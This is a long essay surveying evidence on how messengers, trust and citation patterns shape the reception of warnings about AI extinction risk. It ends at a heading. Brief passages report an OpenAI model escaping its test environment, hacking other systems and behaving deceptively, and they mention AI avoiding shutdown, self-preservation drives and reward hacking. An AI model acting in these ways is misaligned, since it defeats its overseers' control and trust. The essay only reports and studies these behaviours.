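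In July, the script told participants to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that warnings about future dangers no longer seemed like scaremongering.

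The August script dropped the executives and added the incident at the same time, so the result doesn't show whether a real incident worked better than a famous name. A version with both, or with neither, would have shown which change mattered. The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. Engagious gives no group sizes or scores. Focus groups are usually small, and they are better for finding out why people react as they do than for measuring how many do.

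The August story may also have worked because it was vivid, whether or not it was true. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an experiment with short stories, recommends vivid accounts of AI risk, particularly ones that put a human face on the risk.

The difference between liberals and conservatives is still worth taking seriously because both groups heard the same July script. It is the only result here in which one audience responded well and another badly to the same AI warning from the same people. Conservatives may have distrusted the three men, or they may have been less ready to believe in catastrophe whoever described it. Engagious did not test another speaker with them, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

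*Paper Summary* (2023), another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Alexia Georgiadis tested real news items for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival. In each of ten surveys, 50 Americans or Dutch people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after reading an article or watching a video. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the events most likely to wipe out humanity, and the share who added AI or moved it up the list ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the item.

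A CNN video with Stephen Hawking's name in the title did especially well. One reader of the post attributed this to Hawking's reputation as a genius whom few people found politically divisive. Another replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had done nothing remarkable, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who spoke very smoothly. The study can't settle this disagreement because the items also differed in speakers, wording, length and format, and videos generally outperformed articles. With 50 people per item, a result of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. There was also no control group, so some of the rise may have come from asking people about AI and extinction twice.

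Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured opinion at a single evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, spoke about the book for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience could do the same.

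About 180 people came to Soares's talk about the book, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The survey offered only seven broad ranges to choose from, so the median moved up by just one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book about this risk and was not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll.

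Attendees responded differently depending on how much they already knew. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The newcomers may have raised their estimates because the arguments were new to them, or equally because they deferred to a fluent speaker on a Harvard stage. To separate these explanations, someone else would have had to give the same talk to a similar audience. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this was one event with one speaker, and that some attendees may have felt pressure to give the answer that seemed expected.

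### The missing experiment

No published randomised study appears to have tested the same extinction warning under different names. The nearest is the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which randomly gave each AI expert a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. The survey aimed to compare arguments, so each author's text was different, and Joy's was mainly about technologies other than AI. If Russell's passage had moved people more than Joy's, the reason could have been Russell's name or what he wrote.

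Campaigners have paid for larger experiments, but these vary the harm described in the message rather than its author. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of all the harms tested. These results show how weak the message itself can be, so a study of messengers that used a different topic, such as data centres' energy use, might be a poor guide to how people would respond to a claim as extreme as extinction.

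The gap is a little surprising, since campaigners on other subjects have long considered the messenger as well as the message. In *Messages frames and messengers*, a communications specialist with more than ten years in climate work looked for an organisation that trains trusted non-experts, such as doctors and religious leaders, to talk about AI safety with sceptical adults, and found none.

The experiment would be easy to run without deceiving participants, because the one-sentence statement of May 2023 has such varied signatories. They include Hinton and Bengio, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of less famous researchers. A researcher could truthfully attribute the same sentence to a Turing Award winner, a chief executive or an unknown scientist, and show it unattributed to a fourth group. Each category would need several signatories, since a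 result for Altman alone might only reflect what the public thinks of him.

Half of each group should read the sentence alone, and half should read it with a page of reasons. If Yudkowsky is right that argument screens off authority, the name should matter less to readers who have the reasons and can follow them. A ninth group would read something unrelated, to measure how much estimates change just from answering the same question twice.

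Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people for each label to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Nine groups of that size would total 4,500 people, not far beyond the size of Social Change Lab's trial. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many people. Testing whether the effect of the name differs between liberals and conservatives, as the July dial tests suggest it might, would also take a larger sample.

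Participants should estimate the danger before and after reading, then have a chance to do something that takes a little effort, such as writing to a politician. A month later, the researchers should ask for the estimate again, reminding half the participants who the speaker was. That would test whether a warning from a distrusted speaker becomes more persuasive once people stop thinking about its source.

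This experiment would still leave out the editors, officials and reviewers who help decide which warnings the public sees. The method Huber and colleagues used would suit these groups better. An eminent scientist and an unknown one would write a new paper on AI risk together, and researchers would send it to journal reviewers, newspaper editors and legislators' staff under one name, the other or neither.

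## Surveys of whom the public and experts trust

Until someone runs that experiment, the nearest substitute is polls that ask people whom they trust on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, paid for one of the more detailed polls, in which the firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), AI researchers at universities were the most trusted guides on AI safety, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69% of people named AI researchers or international bodies, while AI companies and their leaders scored much lower.

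One in five people trusted nobody. The share was 35% among those who had never used AI and 30% among those who were very concerned about its long-term impact.

Trust also varied with knowledge of AI. Bryson Gillette scored people on 16 questions about what AI can already do. High scorers, about a quarter of the sample, trusted university researchers most, but 26% of high scorers trusted nobody. Low scorers, about 300 people, trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and nonprofits.

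The test may partly measure whom people had already listened to, so the results don't necessarily show that people trust companies less as they learn more about AI. Two of the questions asked whether AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so a person who had read and believed a safety warning would have scored higher. People who called themselves experts, used AI often or worked in the technology industry thought more like the low scorers and were more open to company involvement.

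The Future of Life Institute had an interest in the result of the 2025 poll. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and it presented the poll as a "clear mandate" for independent oversight. It also invited independent researchers to run similar surveys.

Polls by other groups also put scientists first, though they asked different questions. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, more than trusted anyone else. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% did not trust them at all. University researchers also led narrowly before ChatGPT. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) describes a survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford University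 in which 50% of Americans trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the US military.

### AI scientists compared with other scientists

Coming first in a list that includes chief executives does not require much trust. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) makes a harder comparison, between AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. National samples of between 1,500 and 1,750 American adults responded to 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score means a better opinion. The table gives five of the 13.

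| | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Do not cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Do not cause unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans consider AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists but a good deal less trustworthy. Psychologists divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, and people's judgments of the two differ here much as they do for a company's chief scientist.

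Walter and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to prudence, one of five qualities that the 13 statements measure, and especially to the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. AI scientists got their lowest score on that statement in both 2024 and 2025. However, they fell furthest behind scientists in general on trustworthiness, with a gap of 0.59 compared with 0.52 for unintended consequences. The two gaps are almost identical when AI scientists are compared with climate scientists, so prudence is part of the explanation but probably not all of it. People did not think AI scientists much more likely than other scientists to cut corners, so they seem to fear the consequences of the work more than carelessness in doing it.

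This belief could help or hurt a scientist who warns about AI. People who already expect unintended consequences may readily accept a warning about them, but may also distrust a member of the profession they think is causing them. The survey asked about AI scientists as a single group, so its scores don't distinguish academic critics from company engineers.

### Trust in companies and their executives in 2026

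Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% had a lot. Trust in businesses generally is not much higher. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust them a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025.

Public distrust of AI companies is widespread but may not be strongly held. In *The AI Trust Report*, published by the polling company Morning Consult, Laughlin (2026) asked 1,048 adults in May which of a list of statements they agreed with. Only 12% agreed that AI companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so most people chose neither statement. In separate polling, 73% had no opinion about Anthropic, a leading AI developer.

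A third of Laughlin's respondents agreed that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks, and only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about them. Some critics make nearly the opposite complaint, that executives exaggerate the danger to sell their products. Laughlin's poll included no statement about exaggeration, so it can't show which complaint is more common.

The executives who warn most about AI are not the most trusted. In a poll of young adults that TechSpot reported in August 2026, 31% trusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, 30% Elon Musk and 29% Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Only 24% trusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has made warnings about AI a large part of his public role. Familiarity may explain this order better than the four executives' statements about risk.

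These results do not show whose warnings persuade people. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore share that concern while distrusting the leaders of AI companies, some of whom have been among the most prominent people to voice it. Either these people got the idea elsewhere, or they believed the executives on this point while distrusting them in general. The second is quite possible, because a chief executive who warns about AI can seem to be speaking against their own interests. A question about general trust cannot detect this.

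A trust ranking also doesn't show how much the messenger matters. The experiments that attributed the same text to a scientist or a journalist, or to a human or a machine, found little or no difference in persuasion. Respondents can sincerely say they trust scientists most and still react mainly to a text's content.

Walter and colleagues found that in 2025 liberals rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, averaged across all 13 statements. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, that AI had not become politicised, "at least not yet".

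Republicans' and Democrats' views of the companies have since diverged. According to Axios (2026), OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026. Laughlin tracked net trust, the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it, across ten AI brands. Among Democrats it fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18.

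Liberals thus lean towards the scientists, though only slightly, and Republicans lean towards the companies. In the dial tests of July 2026, however, the script that relied on executives' warnings did better with liberals, perhaps because conservatives trusted the companies too much to worry.

### Why people reject the extinction statement

A survey team asked 1,101 Americans on an online panel for their opinion of the May 2023 extinction statement and their reasons. The statement had famous signatories whom a sceptic could have objected to. The team sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed with the statement, some of whom gave more than one reason.

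| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

None of these reasons concerns the signatories. The last one came from only two people, so any complaints about who had signed were probably very rare. But the statement is a single sentence that names nobody, and many respondents may not have known who was behind it. The result is better evidence of how people react to the claim than of how they react to Hinton or Altman.

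People are also bad at identifying their own reasons. The survey team warned that respondents' explanations might be rationalisations. In the Nobel laureate experiment, a reviewer who rejected Inoua's paper could sincerely have blamed its tables, which other reviewers rated more highly when the paper carried Smith's name. Similarly, someone who dislikes Silicon Valley executives could respond to a statement signed by those executives by saying that climate change matters more.

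The same team's surveys give little support to the suspicion that people, without saying so, judge AI risk by whether others like them are worried, and that too many of those speaking about it are white male technologists. Women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulation and a pause. But they might have been even more worried if more of the prominent voices had been women.

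### Why experts disagree

AI experts know the people who issue these warnings far better than the public does, so personal reputation could matter more to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, who emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

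Respondents' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drive for self-preservation. Across both groups, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought such risks were generally overstated.

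Field attributes this largely to unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

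The overall link is weaker than that comparison suggests. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. Some of the correlation must come from safety researchers, who know the terms and chose to work on the danger. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Some experts may also have skipped the safety literature because its authors seemed unserious, in which case their unfamiliarity would be a result of the authors' reputation rather than a separate explanation for their doubts. Field's survey did not ask about this.

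The results from the passages that Field randomly assigned were also inconclusive. Readers found Stuart Russell's passage the most convincing, but none of the passages shifted opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could have detected only a very large effect. When asked what was wrong with their passage, most of the respondents Field quotes criticized its reasoning, especially the extrapolation of trends. One dismissed it by association, writing that it smelled of the thinking in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's books.

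### Declining to answer

A survey of how many researchers are worried is better evidence than the alarm of a few eminent ones. The largest such survey had reached 2,778 AI researchers by the end of 2023. AI Impacts, a research group partly funded by organisations that promote effective altruism, invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues. Half of those who answered put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more.

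Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked researchers to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers accept. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

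Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because it came from strangers. She also criticised the choice of venues for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics.

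Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. On the link with effective altruism (EA), she said she could "probably denounce EA or something", but added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct.

Grace replies more fully in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. It showed the organisers' affiliations, but response rates were similar across different logos and affiliations. Of the people contacted, 15% took part, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. A very small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-participants had stayed away because of their opinions. Grace doubted the figure was that high and thought the effect would be small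 even if it was.

A rough calculation supports her. If 85% of the researchers invited did not take part and a tenth of those refused on principle, the refusers were 8.5% of everyone invited. Suppose that all the refusers would have put the risk at zero, and that the other nonparticipants would have answered as the participants did. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the responses AI Impacts received, instead of the 50th. On one of its two sets of extinction questions, the answer at the 45th percentile was still 5%.

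AI Impacts has a second argument against the charge that AI safety enthusiasts inflated the result. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This answers the charge well, but it lends some support to Dietterich's other complaint, that most respondents did not analyze the risk carefully. People who have barely thought about a subject have no considered estimate to report, and they may write 5% just because the question presents a disaster as possible. Grace does not consider the forecasts very reliable either, but she thinks they matter because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

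## Publication and citation counts for university, company and nonprofit authors

Counts of papers and citations show whose work researchers use, or at least mention, in their own. A high citation count is good evidence that researchers noticed a work, but weak evidence that they believed it. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* of research on the safety of "transformative" AI, warn that citations at best measure how much discussion a paper gets. They think this is a poor guide to its importance, since a topic can dominate Twitter without mattering much.

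Citation counts also miss some kinds of influence. No index records an author persuading a minister in a private meeting, and indexes capture little of how research is used in policy. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) used data from Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research in policy documents, news, blogs and social media. Altmetric gives a newspaper article more weight than a blog post and combines all the mentions into one attention score, so a paper can score highly without any official having read it.

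### Universities publish more and companies collect more citations

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from five companies and six American universities. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation". They then used a language model to discard papers that weren't about safety or reliability, which left 1,178.

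Computer science papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work for OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. This adjustment reduced the universities' total from 795 safety and reliability papers to 438, and the companies' total from 383 to 255. On average, the universities' researchers therefore made up about 55% of the authors on the papers they contributed to, and the companies' researchers about 67%.

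Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. They show those citations only in a chart, but give exact citation counts for all generative AI research, again adjusted for authorship.

| | Citations per paper | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 64 | 17,709 |
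| Meta | 196 | 64 | 12,584 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 62 | 8,127 |
| All five companies | 78 | 1,527 | 119,845 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 969 | 69,453 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 369 | 11,973 |
| University of Washington | 30 | 433 | 13,010 |
| Stanford | 24 | 828 | 19,701 |
| All six universities | 22 | 3,578 | 78,858 |

Working for a company doesn't guarantee an audience, since Microsoft averaged hardly more citations per paper than the University of Washington. *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, also reports that Microsoft's safety articles from 2019 to 2024 averaged 99.7 citations, a little above Carnegie Mellon's 90.3. Meta's averaged 70.5, Amazon's 59 and IBM's 45.

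A single paper can also greatly change these totals. Strauss and colleagues' data lack the roughly 13,000 citations to OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

That paper shows why a citation to "safety" work need not mean that anyone took a warning seriously. It describes a way to make a language model do what its users ask, and other researchers cite it because they use the method. Strauss and colleagues count such work as alignment, which in their categories includes making systems functional and helpful as well as harmless. Alignment and testing account for most of the companies' lead, while universities receive most of the citations to work on ethics and bias. Few of the 1,178 papers are likely to argue that AI could cause a catastrophe.

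### Why company papers do better

Companies' citation advantage predates today's chatbots. Färber and Tampakis studied AI papers published in journals and conferences from 2012 onwards. About 72,000 had only university authors, 3,800 had university and company authors, and 1,500 had only company authors. Company papers averaged 83.6 citations, joint papers averaged 70, and university papers averaged about a fifth as many as company papers. A few famous papers inflate these averages. Google's BERT, a 2018 paper on a language model, had more than 15,000 citations, which alone added about ten to the company average. But Färber and Tampakis also ranked papers by percentile, which limits the effect of outliers, and still concluded that papers with company authors receive significantly more citations.

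Company papers may receive more citations because employees of large companies do better research, or at least research that needs computers few universities can afford. These employees may also choose popular subjects earlier. In one comparison that Färber and Tampakis describe, university papers began to mention fashionable topics about two years after company papers did. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that papers involving companies received around twice as many citations as others, and that they still received more after it adjusted for topic.

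Hiring may also partly explain why company papers are cited more. Färber and Tampakis cite evidence that researchers who leave universities for industry tend to be those whose work already had more impact. If so, some of the citations that seem to come from a company's name would have gone to these researchers wherever they worked.

A company's name probably accounts for some of the citations its papers receive. When Tomkins and colleagues let reviewers see who had written a conference paper, a top company's name roughly doubled the odds of a favourable review, and acceptance at a good conference brings readers. Azoulay and colleagues found that papers gained citations when their authors' standing rose, but the gain was far too small to produce a gap as wide as the one between OpenAI and Stanford.

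### Nonprofits are mostly missing

Strauss and colleagues have no category for independent nonprofits. If three Berkeley professors write a paper with someone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Berkeley gets credit for three-quarters of the paper and the remaining quarter is left out of the comparison. Färber and Tampakis used an organisation database that labels nonprofits, but they analysed only companies and degree-granting institutions. ETO ranks organisations of any kind by their number of safety articles, and its top ten are universities, companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Nonprofits that specialise in AI risk are small, so their absence from a ranking by volume is weak evidence about how often researchers cite each of their papers.

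Riedel and Deibel did count nonprofits. They tried to collect all the conventionally formatted research that 17 organisations with a safety focus produced between 2016 and 2020, about 360 items. The 17 included companies, university centres and independent groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Ought. An organisation got credit for a paper if an author worked there or if the paper acknowledged its funding, and citations were split equally among the organisations credited. Unlike Strauss and colleagues' method, this rule credits nonprofits for research they funded at universities. Even so, the largest contributors of technical papers were DeepMind, OpenAI (which had begun as a nonprofit) and two university centres, one at Berkeley and one at Oxford.

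Riedel and Deibel caution that four of the organisations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, support research in unusual ways that make their output hard to assess. Because their database is built around organisations, it can also miss work by individuals. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that it included AugMix, a 2019 paper with Dan Hendrycks as first author and co-authors from DeepMind, but omitted another Hendrycks paper from the same year that had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations. The commenter, who admitted to being biased, thought such omissions were hardest on junior doctoral students.

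Of these two papers, the one without DeepMind co-authors was cited more, which is weak evidence against the theory that prominent co-authors bring citations. Färber and Tampakis's averages are no clearer. Joint university and company papers were cited far more than university papers, but less than papers written by companies alone. When Färber and Tampakis included patents and other documents from outside journals and conferences, joint work was cited more than company-only work.

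No published study appears to have measured whether a nonprofit's work gains citations when someone from a university or company joins as co-author. A fair test would compare papers by the same nonprofit researchers with and without such co-authors. It would still need to account for the likelihood that professors join the more promising projects.

### Peer review, preprints and blog posts

Publication counts differ in whether they include preprints (papers posted online before or instead of peer review) and blog posts as research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh limited an earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), to peer-reviewed work to ensure quality, and acknowledged that this excluded a significant part of the field. For their 2026 comparison of AI safety with AI ethics, they took every paper from two well-known ethics conferences. Safety has no exclusive peer-reviewed conference, so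 they extended their earlier collection with preprints from the websites of 35 prominent laboratories and researchers.

The 2026 collection included ethics papers that reviewers at certain conferences had accepted, but safety preprints qualified based on who had posted them, so an unknown author's preprint had little chance of inclusion.

Strauss and colleagues count the research posts that Anthropic and OpenAI publish on their own websites, because the scholarly database they used contains no Anthropic papers. This is reasonable in a study of companies and universities, but it means they count company posts as research but not posts by nonprofits or independent writers.

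Peer review works as a mark of status partly because it is slow and takes effort. Riedel and Deibel mention "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares that was available by 2017 but not formally published until 2020. A count of peer-reviewed work would have missed it for three years. Strauss and colleagues' study was published more quickly, circulating as a preprint in 2025 and appearing in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Access* in 2026.

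Safety research has moved into the main machine learning conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the papers accepted by a set of leading conferences, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%, and 97.1% of the papers appeared at mainstream conferences rather than ethics ones. ETO defines safety research far more loosely, and its model found about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts that at about 2% of AI research and reports an average of 28 citations per safety article, compared with 16 for AI articles generally. By that broad definition, researchers don't avoid the subject. Neither count shows whether they took up safety research because of the warnings, the arrival of ChatGPT or the money.

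### How much safety and ethics researchers use each other's work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first score measured engagement with the other field. A paper that never mentions that field gets a 1, one that cites it in passing gets a 2, and one that discusses its positions gets a 3 or 4. The second score measured how far the paper joins the two fields' ideas in a single framework. Scores of 3 and above counted as high.

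| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High engagement** | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 95.4% of papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |

The 95.4% includes papers that cite the other field in passing, which scores only 2. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. A further 21% of the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers mention it without engaging much.

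Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics and six from safety. Some of the ethics papers argue that fears of losing control assume abilities that real systems often lack, or that talk of extinction hides harms that AI already causes. Even among papers that refer to the other field, only 5.5% of the ethics papers and 0.9% of the safety papers openly reject it. The study leaves out social media and forums such as LessWrong, where researchers may be less polite.

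The model's scoring was not very precise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with and changed their own where they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures overstate how well two independent judges would agree, because they partly reflect the researchers adopting the model's view. The exact number of confrontational papers is therefore uncertain, but a different judge would probably not find them common.

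Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship among AI safety and ethics researchers. They used 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and left out preprints, partly to avoid counting a paper twice. They classified each paper by its share of safety and ethics keywords, and each author by the keywords in all their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same group. If the groups were of similar size and people chose collaborators at random, about half would.

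The best-connected 1% of authors, about 45 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% lay on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile. But when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors. The fields also overlap, since 51% of authors had both safety and ethics keywords.

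Co-authors read each other's drafts and can vouch for each other, so having few co-authors across the two fields may keep a reputation made in one from reaching the other. However, Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration, and people can also read authors they don't write with.

### *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Two of the works that shaped the field came from different kinds of author. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book argues that an AI far more capable than people could be disastrous if its goals were even slightly wrong, as with a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley released the preprint *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016.

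Roytburg and Miller describe the later work as the one that turned the concerns of Bostrom and Yudkowsky into a technical research programme. It set out five problems:

- avoiding negative side effects, such as damage a robot does on the way to its goal;
- avoiding reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task;
- scalable oversight, or supervising a system when people can check only some of what it does;
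- safe exploration, so that a system doesn't learn by trying something disastrous;
- robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions unlike those in training.

Roytburg and Miller link the first of these to Bostrom's paperclips and the third to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

Roytburg and Miller chose their safety keywords from surveys organised around the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the paper as one of several guides to which laboratories and researchers to include in their collection. *Concrete Problems* therefore helped to define what these studies count as AI safety. Such studies cite Bostrom more as an early influence on the field, and sometimes criticise that influence. Strauss and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* as a source of the "existential risk philosophy" that they blame, along with commercial motives, for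 drawing companies away from studying harm to present users. They argue that this philosophy spread through the companies and eventually reached universities too.

Comparing citation totals for *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems* would not show which kind of author was better received. Philosophers, lawyers and economists can all cite a book about the future of humanity, often to disagree with it, while citations to *Concrete Problems* more often come from people working on one of its problems. *Superintelligence* was also a bestseller, and its citation count leaves out most of its readers because they don't write papers.

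*Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems* had authors with different employers, but they also differed in almost every other way. *Superintelligence* is a long philosophical argument about machines that did not exist, while *Concrete Problems* is a short technical agenda about the machine learning of its day, with everyday examples such as a cleaning robot. The affiliations listed on *Concrete Problems* may well have helped a preprint without journal review, since researchers in 2016 would have recognised Google, OpenAI and Stanford. But it also described problems, such as reward hacking, that those researchers could have started experimenting on the next day, and *Superintelligence* offered nothing so easy to begin.

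## Warnings from Turing Award winners

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. They had long been allies. LeCun had worked under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s, and in 2022 both were still defending deep learning in interviews with VentureBeat against critics who said it had "hit a wall". In 2023, Hinton and Bengio began to warn that AI could end humanity, but LeCun said it would not. Their shared award and field make their views easier to compare than those in *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came from people with little in common.

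### What each of them gave as a reason

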